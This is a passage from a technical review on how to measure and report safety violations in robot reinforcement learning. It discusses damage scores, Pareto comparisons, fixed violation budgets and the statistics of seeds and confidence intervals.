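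Dividing violations by episode length also hides how many steps were unsafe. A one-legged robot that falls after 20 steps, 17 of them unsafe, scores 0.85, and so does one that spends 850 of 1,000 steps in violation. Eckel and colleagues see the division as an advantage because it stops a method from looking safe just because its episodes end early. For assessing hardware damage, though, the duration of a continuous violation in seconds is more informative.

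### How bad each violation was

EMCC still treats every unsafe step as equally bad. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeVLA-Bench* that a yes-or-no test with a 200-newton limit treats contacts of 201 and 500 newtons alike.

A lab can instead measure how far each reading goes past a safe value. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) does this for a pole on a cart, averaging over the episode how many degrees the pole tilts beyond a 7-degree margin. This average combines the size of a violation with its duration, so one step at 17 degrees counts the same as ten steps at 8 degrees. If the readings were forces, the average could hide a single spike large enough to break the gripper.

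Fan and colleagues score only the worst moment of each episode. They divide the amount over the limit by the gap between the limit and a level they call severe, and cap the result at 1. With a limit of 200 newtons and a severe level of 400, a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 scores 1. This puts forces, tilts and distances on one scale, but the cap gives 500 and 5,000 newtons the same score. They tested trained policies, not their training. Among these, 15 that succeeded in more than 90 per cent of tabletop tasks still broke a safety condition in 18 to 28 per cent of episodes.

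Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, go further and estimate damage. Their software runs alongside two household simulators and gives each tracked object, including the robot, a health score that starts at 100 and falls towards 0. For mechanical damage, it does the following at every step:

1. It splits each contact force on a part into a component along the part's acceleration, as in a blow or a drop, and the remainder, as in squeezing.
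2. It computes load = α × (sum of the first components) + β × (sum of the remainders), where α and β set the part's sensitivity to each kind of force.
3. It subtracts Λ × max(0, load − threshold) from the part's health, where Λ sets how fast damage builds up.
4. It takes the health of the worst part as the health of the whole object.

A wineglass has a threshold of 15 and Λ = 100, so a load of 16 destroys it in one step. The robot has a threshold of 70 and Λ = 0.2, so a load of 80 removes 2 points per step and destroys it in 50 steps. Heat damage grows with how far the temperature is outside a safe range, and fluid damage grows with the amount of liquid touching the object. Only one of the two simulators supports heat and fluid damage.

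The benchmark has 32 tasks, and robots often completed a task far more often than they completed it safely. GR00T, a general-purpose robot model from Nvidia, opened a microwave door in 92 per cent of attempts but did so without damage in only 4 per cent. Balaji and colleagues also trained a robot from scratch to put a plate on a counter. When it was rewarded only for completing the task, it learned to drop the plate, and almost none of its completions were safe. Adding a penalty for damage raised the share of safe completions to more than 80 per cent.

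They also trained policies from simulated human demonstrations and ran them on a real Franka arm. Removing the damaging demonstrations before training cut unsafe behaviour from 75 to 15 per cent and left task success about the same. This is encouraging evidence that simulated damage corresponds to unsafe behaviour on a real robot, but it comes from ten trials per method on each of two tasks. The team also had to judge damage by observation, because a real arm has no health score.

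The main weakness for safe exploration is that people set the damage parameters by hand. The robot's α is 0.01, so a blow with a force of 1,000 along the direction of acceleration adds only 10 to the load, far below the threshold of 70. A lab worried about its gearbox would probably want a much higher α. Balaji and colleagues expect language and vision models to help set such parameters. In *Damage Risk Quantification for Robot Collisions Using Vision-Language Models*, Kiemel, Öztop and Asfour asked several models to rate the risk of damage in 100 images of imminent collisions. The ratings were plausible but varied from model to model, so two labs comparing results would have to use the same values.

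Most of these results describe policies after training. But Balaji and colleagues show that damage can serve as the cost in a CMDP, and a lab could add up the damage over a whole training run. The limit d would then be in health points.

### When the violations happened

The time to the last violation is easy to understand, but a single violation can change it greatly. In the early-burst run, one extra violation in the final episode would move the time to the last violation from episode 100 to episode 1,000, but would hardly change the point by which 90 per cent of violations had occurred.

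Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026) report that point for their own method in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The method learns a policy together with a barrier function, which bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state. When the simulated robot enters an unsafe state, the method replaces the chosen action with a similar one that should lead back to safety. The cost rates in the table follow from the published counts and training lengths.

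| Robot | Violations | Training steps | Cost rate | 90% had occurred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4,211 | 50,000 | 0.084 | 82% of training |
| Car on a hill | 342 | 50,000 | 0.007 | 82% |
| Inverted pendulum | 24 | 200,000 | 0.0001 | 7% |
| One-legged hopper | 5,250 | 600,000 | 0.009 | 69% |
| Two-legged walker | 7,289 | 600,000 | 0.012 | 27% |
| Four-legged ant | 105,113 | 600,000 | 0.175 | 53% |
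| Humanoid | 923 | 1,000,000 | 0.0009 | 21% |

Majumdar and colleagues take these figures to show that violations decline significantly later in training. That is true of the walker, whose violation rate after 90 per cent of its violations had occurred was about a twenty-fourth of the rate before. It is much less true of the pendulum and the car. If violations were spread evenly, 90 per cent of them would have occurred by 90 per cent of the way through training, so reaching that share at 82 per cent means only that the rate roughly halved near the end. The timing also needs to be reported with the total, because the ant's last tenth of violations came to about 10,500, more than any other robot had in all of training.

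The paper gives no such counts for the four methods it compares against, saying that their formulations do not allow for a measured amount of violation. This reason is weak, because the unsafe states are mostly defined by heights, positions and angles, and a lab can count visits to them under any learner. Without those counts, the paper can show that its final policies often did better than the others, but not that its method explored more safely.

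Timing measures can also leave out the start of training, which matters most for safe exploration. *CSPO* (2026) reports how often the average cost exceeded the limit and how long each recovery took, but it counts violation frequency only after the first 30 per cent of training, so the early-burst run would have no violations. Excluding the start is reasonable when judging whether a method eventually stays within the limit, but not when judging how safely it explores.

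### The numbers to publish

A lab can tell all of these cases apart with a short set of figures.

| Figure | What it tells apart |
|---|---|
| Total violations, with the number of training steps | a safer run and one with clean steps added at the end |
| Total excess over a stated cost limit | a steady run and an oscillating one |
| Step by which 90% of violations had occurred | an early burst and violations that never stop |
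| Longest unbroken violation, in seconds | one long push and many brief ones |
| Worst single violation, in physical units | a contact of 201 newtons and one of 500 |

The lab should also release the raw event log, because every figure in the table depends on choices that another lab may make differently. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,745 violations when they set the hopper's minimum height at 0.80 metres, 2,155 at 0.75 metres, and none at 0.70 metres. Elsewhere, the same paper reports 5,250 violations for the 0.80-metre limit, probably from a different run. If the logs recorded the hopper's height at every step, anyone could apply the same limit to both runs.

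For each violation, the log should give the episode, the step, the condition the robot broke, the measured value and the duration. It should also mark every time a human stopped the robot. The safest choice is to publish the full measured signal, because another lab may use a stricter limit. If the first lab logged only forces above 20 newtons, a second lab with a limit of 15 could not recover the contacts between 15 and 20 newtons. One force reading per step takes only about 4 megabytes for a million steps.

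## Comparing performance at equal safety

When one method earns more return and another commits fewer violations, the two numbers alone do not show which method did better. A lab can combine them by assigning a penalty to each violation, or it can compare returns at the same level of violations. The second approach is usually better, because the size of the penalty is hard to justify and can change which method ranks first.

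### When neither method dominates

One method Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both return and number of violations and better on at least one. A method that no other method dominates is Pareto-efficient. Suppose three methods train the peg-insertion arm. The first ends with a return of 80 after 200 violations, the second with 70 after 20, and the third with 65 after 50. The second dominates the third, so the lab can discard the third. The first two are Pareto-efficient, so the lab needs more information than the table contains to choose between them.

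Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, tried to rank such methods with a weighted score. They tested eight constrained algorithms on industrial planning problems, not robots, but the scoring would work the same way for either. In one problem, the algorithm schedules production and maintenance for three compressors over a month. The reward is the money spent, with a minus sign, and the cost covers failures such as unmet demand and overdue maintenance. The score is:

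S = α × (reward, rescaled to 0–1) − (1 − α) × (cost, rescaled to 0–1)

The weight α runs from 0, where only safety matters, to 1, where only reward matters. Ramanujam and colleagues try 101 evenly spaced weights. They define the best performer as the algorithm that wins at the most weights. The table shows the Pareto-efficient algorithms. Its last column follows from the published averages if the rescaling covers all eight algorithms.

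| Algorithm | Reward | Cost | Share of weights at which it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −1,273 | 20 | 36% |
| FOCOPS | −1,143 | 616 | 25% |
| SAC-Lag and SAC-PID (tied) | −274 | 11,461 | 40% |

SAC-Lag and SAC-PID ranked highest, even though their costs were more than 450 times the limit of 25. Only one of the eight algorithms, TRPO-Lagrangian, met the limit. Rescaling causes this ranking because it sets the worst algorithm's cost to 1, which shrinks a cost of 616 to about 0.05. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling can favour high-reward methods.

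The score also depends on which other algorithms are in the comparison. In a second version of the problem, where compressors break down at random, TRPO-Lagrangian's results hardly changed, with a reward of −1,217 and a cost of 21. But it became the best performer, winning at just over half of the weights, because FOCOPS no longer beat it at the middle weights. FOCOPS's cost had risen to 962, and P3O now dominated it.

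Ranking by a weighted sum can also exclude a method that some users should choose. In the version with breakdowns, P3O had a reward of −1,179 and a cost of 939. It would be the best choice under a cost limit of 1,000, but it doesn't rank first at any weight. On three of the eight problems in the main comparison, no algorithm met the limit of 25, yet one still ranked best by score.

A lab with a cost limit should apply it before comparing returns, as Safety Gym's ranking rule does. Ramanujam and colleagues also plot the score against α, which is more useful than naming a single winner because it shows where the ranking changes.

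### Two different curves

Training two methods with the same cost limit does not guarantee equal safety. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag and SAC-Lag with a limit of 25. On two tasks, SAC-Lag ended with costs of 5.4 and 0.4, while PPOLag used most of its allowance. PPOLag also had the higher return on both tasks, but some of that lead may have come from taking more risk.

A safety–performance curve can separate the two explanations. There are two kinds, which answer different questions.

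| | Final-policy curve | Learning curve against violations |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | cost limit d, or the measured cost of the final policy | violations so far in training |
| Vertical axis | return of the final policy | return reached so far |
| Training needed | a new set of runs for every limit | one set of runs, with a log |
| Question | How much return does a stricter limit cost after training? | How much has the robot learned for the harm done so far? |

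To draw the first curve, a lab picks several values of the limit d, trains every method from scratch at each one, and tests the final policies. It should plot return against measured cost as well as against d. On the measured-cost plot, SAC-Lag's points would sit well to the left of PPOLag's, and the lab could raise SAC-Lag's limit until the measured costs matched.

CRAX includes a small sweep of this kind. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to each limit on every task. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the return much more than raising it to 35 increased the return. A ranking of methods at a limit of 25 may therefore not hold at 15, where some methods could lose far more return than others. The sweep covers only PPOLag, so it cannot show whether this happens.

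A fuller sweep is feasible in simulation. The main CRAX comparison includes six methods that take a cost limit. Testing each at three limits with ten seeds per limit would take 180 runs per task. An unconstrained PPO run on the arm-reaching task took 13 minutes on one graphics processor, so the sweep would take roughly 39 hours if the other methods ran as fast. On a physical arm, a run of 1,000 ten-second attempts would take 2.8 hours, so 180 runs would take 500 hours, not counting resets and repairs.

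The second curve needs no extra training if the lab has kept a log. After each update, the lab plots the current return against the total number of violations so far. The line goes straight up while the robot improves without violations, and runs flat while it commits violations without improving. Measuring return in separate test episodes can cause more violations on a real robot, and the total should include them. The lab can avoid these extra violations by using returns from the training episodes, but exploration noise may lower those returns.

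Only the second curve bears directly on safe exploration. The first is useful to someone who will train in simulation and wants to know how much a stricter limit would reduce performance at deployment.

Ordinary learning curves do not compare methods at equal safety either, because their horizontal axis is training time. In CRAX, P3O learned fastest on average but also overshot the cost limit the most, so it might lose its lead if the axis showed violations instead.

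### Equal averages, different risks

Two policies with the same return and average cost can still carry different risks. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define a violation-depth profile that shows the difference. Imagine stopping an episode at a random moment and adding up the cost so far. The profile shows how likely that total is to have reached each possible value:

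(1 − γ) × Ω(b) = probability that the cost so far is at least b

Ω is the profile and γ is the discount factor, which sets how late the random stop tends to come. The area under the curve of these probabilities equals the expected discounted cost, so a cost limit restricts the area but not the curve's shape.

Suppose one policy makes the arm strike the table at the start of every attempt, at a cost of 10, and another makes it strike the table in one attempt out of ten, at a cost of 100. Both have an average cost of 10 per attempt. If we plot the fraction of attempts whose cost reaches each level, the first policy's curve stays at 1 up to a cost of 10 and then drops to zero, while the second policy's curve stays at 0.1 up to a cost of 100. A lab worried about a cracked gripper would probably prefer the first policy.

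Milosevic and colleagues use the profile to predict when their own training method will agree with an ordinary cost limit. The method acts as if the episode continues after a step of cost c with probability exp(−λc), where λ sets the severity. It favours policies that are likely to survive these random stops. If the curve starts at 1 and falls exponentially, the average cost is at most d exactly when the survival probability is at least 1/(1 + λd). With λ = 0.04 and d = 25, the required probability is 0.5.

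The two invented policies do not fit that pattern. With the same λ, the first has a survival probability of 0.67 and the second 0.90, so the second looks safer even though its blows are heavier. This happens because a blow with a cost of 100 already ends the imaginary episode almost every time, so a blow with a cost of 1,000 can hardly lower the survival probability further.

Milosevic and colleagues drew profiles for unconstrained policies on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The profiles for the running tasks with an ant and a two-legged cheetah came closest to the exponential pattern. Car Button's profile had nearly the exponential shape but the wrong height. On that task, one version of their method either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its return, depending on λ. On Point Goal, where the profile was inconclusive, the same version exceeded the limit after 1 million steps but met it after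 3 million, with an average cost of 23.3. A comparison of final policies therefore also has to use the same length of training for each method.

The profile is easy to add to a results table because it requires only the cost of each step in the test episodes. But it describes one fixed policy, so it does not measure how much harm the robot did while learning.

### Ending the run at a fixed number of violations

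A simple way to compare exploration at equal safety is to give every method the same violation budget, B, which is the total number of violations allowed over the whole training run. The protocol has five steps:

1. Before training, declare the budget, the time limit and the exact definition of a violation.
2. Tell every method the budget and the time limit, and let it use them.
3. Count every violation from the first movement, including those in test episodes and in any pre-training on the robot.
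4. End the run at the B-th violation or at the time limit, whichever comes first.
5. Freeze the policy that the method holds at that point, test it, and report its return, its cost per episode and the reason the run ended.

The method may submit an earlier policy that it rates higher than its latest one, but it has to choose using only data from the run. Otherwise the lab could test dozens of saved policies afterwards and report the one with the best score, which may be due to luck. Violations in the final test belong in a separate column.

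The result can depend on the budget. Suppose two methods, X and Y, train the peg-insertion arm.

| Violations so far | Return of method X | Return of method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 70 |
| 200 | 80 | 72 |

Method Y achieves a higher return than method X at a budget of 20 violations, but X achieves a higher return at 200. A table of results after 200 violations would show only X's lead. Over the additional 180 violations, X gains 20 points of return, or one for every nine violations, while Y gains 2 points, or one for every 90. A lab with a single arm might stop Y at 20 violations, while a lab with a sturdy robot and spare parts would choose X.

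If a method ignores its violation budget, the lab can get results for both budgets from one long run by reading the log at 20 violations and again at 200. A method that plans around its budget needs a separate run for each, because it would probably behave more cautiously with a budget of 20 than with one of 200.

The budget also lets a lab estimate the damage before a study starts. If a study trains four methods with five seeds each and a budget of 20 violations per run, training can cause at most 400 violations.

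The violation budget B is easily confused with the cost limit d, partly because some papers call the limit a "budget". Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, call d the "safety budget". Their method starts training with a strict d and gradually relaxes it to the target, which they found can reduce violations during training. But d resets every episode, while B does not. With d = 25, a policy exactly at its limit would use up a B of 200 in eight episodes.

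### Published uses of a fixed budget

*Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) is the closest published match to this protocol. Bayesian optimisation searches for a machine's best settings in few trials, using a statistical model to choose which to try next. Marco and colleagues allow at most T trials and B failures, where a trial fails if it breaks any constraint. Their method, XsF, adjusts how cautiously it searches based on how many trials and failures it has left.

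XsF has a required probability of success, ρ, at each trial. A failure raises ρ towards 0.99, and raises it more when fewer failures remain in the budget. Between failures, ρ falls towards 0.01, faster when many failures are left for the remaining trials. For example, if ρ is 0.10 and 100 trials remain, a new failure raises ρ to about 0.17 when ten failures are left, but to about 0.99 when only one is left. While ρ is at or below 0.5, XsF weighs the risk of failure alongside other considerations. Above 0.5, it searches only among settings that meet the requirement.

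Marco and colleagues allowed 10 failures in 100 trials and compared XsF with two methods that ignore this budget. They stopped each of the other methods once it had used up the budget and took its last reported result. On a test function with six settings to tune, XsF completed an average of 90 safe trials, compared with 68 and 61 for the others. It also ended closer to the best possible value, with an average gap of 0.09 against 0.33 and 0.14. On a harder function with ten settings, the gaps were nearly equal, at 0.70, 0.75 and 0.74.

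XsF also found a better controller than the competing methods did for a simulated cart-pole, with 15 failures allowed in 100 trials. A trial failed if the cart moved too far along its track, which on a real machine would trigger an emergency stop and require a person to reset it.

The comparison shows that planning around a failure budget can help, but the stopping rule was not quite the same for every method. After using up its budget, XsF could continue with settings whose predicted chance of success was at least 99 per cent, while the other methods had to stop. Some of its lead may come from those extra trials. A stricter test would stop every method after the same number of failures, or let every method switch to a cautious mode.

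A brief literature search found no study on a physical robot that fixed a violation budget for the whole of training, but robot experiments do produce suitable data. In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (2020), a four-legged robot learns to jump by Bayesian optimisation, and each trial yields either a reward or only the information that the robot failed. A lab could use such a record to plot the best jump so far against the number of failures.

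The Learn-to-Race challenge fixed the practice time but not the number of violations. *Learn-to-Race Challenge 2022* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes how ten teams from a first round could enter simulated cars on a track the cars had not seen. Each car had one hour to practise, and the organisers counted its infractions. They then froze the learned parts of the program and scored the car's driving. This is a sensible test of learning within a deadline, but a car could commit any number of infractions during its hour, so the results don't compare returns at equal safety.

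### Objections to budgets

The first objection is that a violation budget means little when compared across robots. A budget of 20 falls for a walking robot has no natural equivalent in time steps with excessive force for an arm. Even on one robot, the count depends on how often the program checks for violations. A push that exceeds the force limit for half a second counts as 50 violations at 100 checks per second and 250 at 500. Marco and colleagues would count it as one, because they count failed trials.

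This objection is correct, and no choice of B fixes it. Budgets can be used to rank methods only on the same task, with the same robot design and the same definition of a violation. Counting each continuous breach as one violation and reporting its duration separately would at least remove the effect of the checking rate.

A robot that stays still also poses a problem, because it never uses its violation budget and is Pareto-efficient whenever every other method commits at least one violation. A lab can fix this by declaring a minimum task score in advance and not ranking methods that fall below it. The score of a simple hand-written controller is a reasonable minimum, because a learner that cannot match it has little practical use.

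There are precedents for judging performance and safety together. Francis and colleagues rank teams first by the share of track segments that the car completes, and compare speed and infractions only between teams with equal shares. They also count getting stuck as an infraction, so that a car is not rated as safe for staying parked. Ramanujam and colleagues say that an algorithm has solved a problem reasonably well only if its reward is within 35 per cent of the optimum and its cost is below 25. That standard is harder to apply to robots, because the optimum is usually unknown.

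The racing challenge also shows why the rest of a scoring rule should use absolute numbers. To separate teams with equal completion, its formula divides each team's infractions by the median across teams. On the final leaderboard for cars with one camera, five of the eight teams had no infractions, so the formula would have had to divide by a median of zero. All five had completed every segment, and speed was enough to separate them.

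If the lab sets a minimum score, it can also use the learning curve to find how many violations a method incurs before it reaches a useful return. In the invented example, method Y reaches a return of 70 within 20 violations. Method X needs more than 20 violations to reach 70, but only X reaches 80.

The most serious objection is that one severe event can outweigh many mild ones. A method that taps the table 20 times and one that breaks the wrist sensor on its twentieth violation have spent the same budget. Adding severity weights would help, but then labs would have to agree on how many taps equal one broken sensor. Separate budgets for each class of severity avoid that exchange rate. For the arm, they might look like this:

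| Class | Highest force in one contact | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 to 40 newtons | 200 |
| Serious | 40 to 100 newtons | 10 |
| Severe | above 100 newtons | 1 |

The run ends as soon as the arm uses up any one of the three budgets. The boundaries between classes should come from hardware limits, such as the rated load of the force sensor. But severe events are rare, so a single unlucky contact can end a run early and make the result depend more on chance. Merging the classes would give a steadier number, but it would hide the event the lab most wants to prevent.

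Finally, a lab could choose the budget at which its own method wins. Declaring several budgets before training, for example 20, 200 and 2,000, makes this harder and shows where the rankings change. On hardware, the largest may be impractical, and the lab can then declare only the first two. It should report each budget's result separately, because averaging them would bring back the problem of choosing weights.

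## Deciding how many runs are enough

Even when two methods have the same violation budget, one can look better just by luck. In the invented comparison, method Y beat method X at a budget of 20 violations, but a second run of each might reverse the order. The number of runs a lab needs depends on the claim it wants to make and on what it counts as one piece of evidence.

### One run or a thousand episodes

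When measuring safety during learning, each training run counts as one piece of evidence. If the peg-insertion arm starts ramming the edge of the hole on its tenth attempt, it will probably do so again on the eleventh, because the policy has hardly changed. Sixty violations from that behavior are therefore closer to one accident than to 60 separate ones. Another run starts from a different randomly initialized network and may never develop the behavior.

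The unit for evaluating the final policy is the test episode, but the lab has to group episodes by the training run that produced the policy. *Let's Play Again* (2019) distinguishes the variability of a single trained model from the variability between models trained with different seeds. A thousand test episodes can measure one policy's safety precisely but give little information about how safe the method's next policy will be.

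A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent episodes that grouped data are worth:

effective episodes = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N episodes, with m in each run, give about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent episodes. The correlation ρ is 0 if all runs are equally safe, and 1 if every run yields a policy that is either always safe or never safe. With ten runs of 100 episodes and ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 episodes are equivalent to about 92 independent ones. Increasing each run to 1,000 episodes adds 9,000 episodes but raises that figure only to about 99.

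### How small samples misled researchers

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm, TRPO, ten times on a simulated running cheetah, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A statistical test gave p = 0.0016, but that exact value deserves little weight because the test covered the whole of training and neighbouring points on a learning curve depend on each other. Still, the gap between the curves was large, and five runs was a high number at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

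Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from those runs to see what a lab with less computing power might have published. One published ranking of two algorithms may well have been backwards. The median score across games needed 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly believed were enough.

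Agarwal and colleagues recommend a different summary, the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the average of the scores left after dropping the lowest quarter and the highest quarter. A single extreme score has little effect on it, and it takes fewer runs than the median to give a stable estimate.

That makes the IQM a good summary of return but a risky one for safety. Suppose eight training runs of the arm have 10, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 40 and 900 violations. The mean is 128 and the IQM is 16. The IQM describes a typical run well, but it drops the run with 900 violations, which would have wrecked the arm. A lab that reports an IQM for violations should also report the worst run.

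A bootstrap interval shows how much a summary statistic might change with new runs. A lab with eight runs draws from them at random eight times, allowing repeats, and computes the statistic. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the results. If there are several tasks, the lab draws separately within each one, which is called a stratified bootstrap.

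The bootstrap works badly with very few runs. Three runs allow only ten different resamples, and none can include a result worse than the worst of the three. Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals from three runs were too narrow, while those from ten were about right. But they combined results from 26 games, so ten runs of each gave them 260 scores, while a lab with one robot task would have only ten. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default, but notes that it generally needs more data to give a tight interval. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, an interval based on Student's t-distribution can work better.

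### How fast the intervals narrow

The most direct evidence for constrained methods comes from CRAX, the fast simulated benchmark. Tomilin and colleagues trained their eight methods with 20 seeds on each of the eight tasks at the easiest level. For each number of seeds, they computed the 95 per cent interval around the average final score and expressed half its width as a percentage of that average.

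| Seeds | Half-width of the interval, averaged over tasks |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

The intervals narrowed only slowly after five seeds, because an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs. Halving its width therefore takes about four times as many runs. Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds for their main results. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5 per cent on two of the navigation tasks and about 30 per cent on the three hardest tasks, where a run sometimes fails to learn anything useful.

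Five seeds are therefore a reasonable minimum in simulation, but they do not guarantee a precise estimate. With a half-width of 22 per cent, the true value behind a measured return of 50 could be anywhere from 39 to 61. Even ten seeds are too few to support every entry in a results table. For example, PPOLag's win over FOCOPS on the easiest Goal task rested on costs of 24.9 and 25.1. A half-width of 5 per cent around a cost of 25 gives a range of about 23.8 to 26.3, so the data do not show which method met the limit.

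Small samples can also make results look more certain than they are. On the arm-reaching and box-pushing tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A lab that stopped at three would have had no sign that later runs would vary more.

These measurements cover final return and final cost. Violations during training may vary more or less between runs than these do, so a lab that studies safe exploration should measure that variation itself.

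### When nothing went wrong

Safety results often include no violations, and the bootstrap is useless in that case. Every resample also has no violations, so the confidence interval runs from zero to zero.

A better approach is to find the highest violation rate at which a clean record would still occur 5 per cent of the time. If each independent trial has a probability p of a violation, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the upper bound:

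p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n once n is large

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Robot papers often report 20 or 30 trials. A robot that commits a violation in one attempt out of eight could still complete 20 trials without one, and few people would accept that rate from a machine working beside them.

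Comparing two methods takes more trials than bounding one. The lab has to choose how often it will accept a false alarm, usually 5 per cent, and how often it wants to detect a real difference, usually 80 per cent. The second figure is the power of the test. If the true violation rates are p₁ and p₂, each method needs about this many trials:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 5 and 10 per cent, the number of trials needed per method is 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430. Larger differences take far fewer trials to detect, about 29 per method for rates of 10 and 40 per cent.

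The time needed to collect enough evidence depends on what counts as one unit of evidence. If the arm needs a 20-second reset after each 10-second attempt, a training run of 1,000 attempts lasts 8.3 hours.

| Goal | Trials | Robot time, if a trial is one test attempt | Robot time, if a trial is one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate below 14% | 20, all clean | 10 minutes | 167 hours |
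| Show a rate below 1% | 300, all clean | 2.5 hours | 2,500 hours |
| Tell 5% from 10% | 430 for each of two methods | 7.2 hours | about 7,200 hours |

The numbers of attempts in the test-attempt column are practical to run, so labs have little excuse for testing a finished arm policy only 20 times. However, these attempts compare only one frozen policy from each method. The last column covers events during training, such as a broken gripper. The 7,200 hours listed there amount to 300 days of continuous operation, so a lab with one arm can't realistically distinguish a 5 per cent chance of breakage per run from a 10 per cent chance by counting breakages.

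Measured quantities, such as return or peak force, carry more information than yes-or-no events. For these quantities, each method needs about 16 × (spread between runs ÷ difference to detect)² runs. If the spread and the difference are both 10 points of return, each method needs about 16 runs.

### An example of fuller reporting

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) compare eight methods in simulation and report safety in more detail than most papers do. Their method, PS2-RL, includes a safety filter that allows only actions from which a learned backup policy can still reach a known safe region. In one task, a vehicle follows a winding path that leaves the lane by design, so the vehicle must follow the path less accurately to stay in the lane. They train each method with ten seeds and test each resulting policy in 1,000 episodes. An episode counts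 as safe only if the vehicle satisfies every constraint at every step.

| Method | Safe episodes, all runs together | IQM over runs (95% interval) | Safe episodes, worst run | Farthest outside the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 30.0% | 16.7% (0–66.7%) | 0% | 1.03 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 73.7% (32.5–99.6%) | 0% | 76.94 m |
| MPS, which switches to a recovery controller | 97.8% | 97.8% (97.5–98.2%) | 96.8% | 0.67 m |
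| SAC with a large fixed penalty | 100% | 100% (100–100%) | 100% | 0 m |
| PS2-RL | 100% | 100% (100–100%) | 100% | 0 m |

The row for SAC-Lag shows why episodes should be grouped by run. If its 10,000 episodes were independent, the 95 per cent interval around 30.0 per cent would run from about 29 to 31 per cent, but the interval over runs is 0 to 66.7 per cent. The published figures would result if three of the ten policies were safe in every episode and the other seven in none. In that case, the experiment produced only ten independent observations of SAC-Lag, regardless of how many episodes each policy drove.

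CPO's IQM is higher than its overall share of safe episodes, because trimming removes some of its worst runs. The last two columns show what the IQM leaves out. At least one CPO policy was never safe, and in one episode the vehicle ended up nearly 77 metres outside the lane.

The two methods with perfect rows deserve different amounts of trust. Ten clean runs put an upper bound of 26 per cent on the chance that the next run will produce an unsafe policy. Those runs are the only evidence that the penalty method is safe, and it occasionally broke the limit, by up to 4 millimetres, on a second task in which a drone flew a loop under a ceiling. PS2-RL also has a mathematical guarantee, which holds as long as the model of the vehicle is accurate.

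These figures describe only trained policies. PS2-RL first trains its backup policy in episodes that end when the vehicle reaches either the safe region or an unsafe state. On a physical vehicle, every episode that ended in an unsafe state would count as a violation.

### Choosing which policy to test

Training produces a series of policies, and a lab has to decide which one to evaluate. Yun and colleagues tested checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) in ten episodes at intervals during training. They then picked one checkpoint per seed and ran the 1,000 episodes on it.

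The separate final test is essential. Suppose a run saves 20 checkpoints, each of which is safe in 90 per cent of episodes. Each checkpoint has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing all ten of its selection episodes, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is more than 99.9 per cent. A lab that published the selected checkpoint's selection score would almost certainly report a perfectly safe policy, even though the policy would be safe in only about 90 per cent of 1,000 fresh episodes.

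This kind of mistake has changed published rankings. Agarwal and colleagues found that the published score for the Atari method CURL was a maximum over evaluations, while the score for an older method, DER, was taken at the end of training. DER scored far above CURL when both were measured by the maximum.

Fresh episodes remove the bias from the score, but two problems remain. Ten episodes are too few to identify a safe checkpoint, since a policy that fails 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of passing all ten. On hardware, the selection episodes also add wear to the robot. A lab should either give every method the same number of checkpoints and selection episodes or skip selection and test the last policy. Skipping selection is simpler and probably better on a real robot.

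Choosing among seeds distorts results more than choosing among checkpoints. Henderson and colleagues criticise papers that report only the best few of many runs. Yun and colleagues' drone results suggest how large the effect can be. For a separate experiment on the filter, they disclosed that they used the policy that tracked best out of ten. Its position error was 0.50 metres, compared with an average of 0.61 metres across all ten.

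### When the robot allows only three to five runs

Three runs per method are rarely enough to settle a comparison. If two methods are equally good and each is run three times, there is a 1 in 10 chance that every run of one beats every run of the other. With five runs each, that chance falls to 1 in 126. With three runs per method, a test on average scores has 80 per cent power only if the true difference is at least about three times the spread between runs. With five, the difference must be about twice the spread.

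Pairing reduces the number of runs needed to compare two methods. The lab writes one list of peg positions and starting poses, uses it for both methods, and analyses the difference within each pair. If paired results have a correlation of 0.75, the comparison needs about a quarter as many runs as it would without pairing. Pairing helps most in test episodes of finished policies, because a difficult peg position is difficult for both. It probably helps less in training runs, because two runs soon diverge even from the same start.

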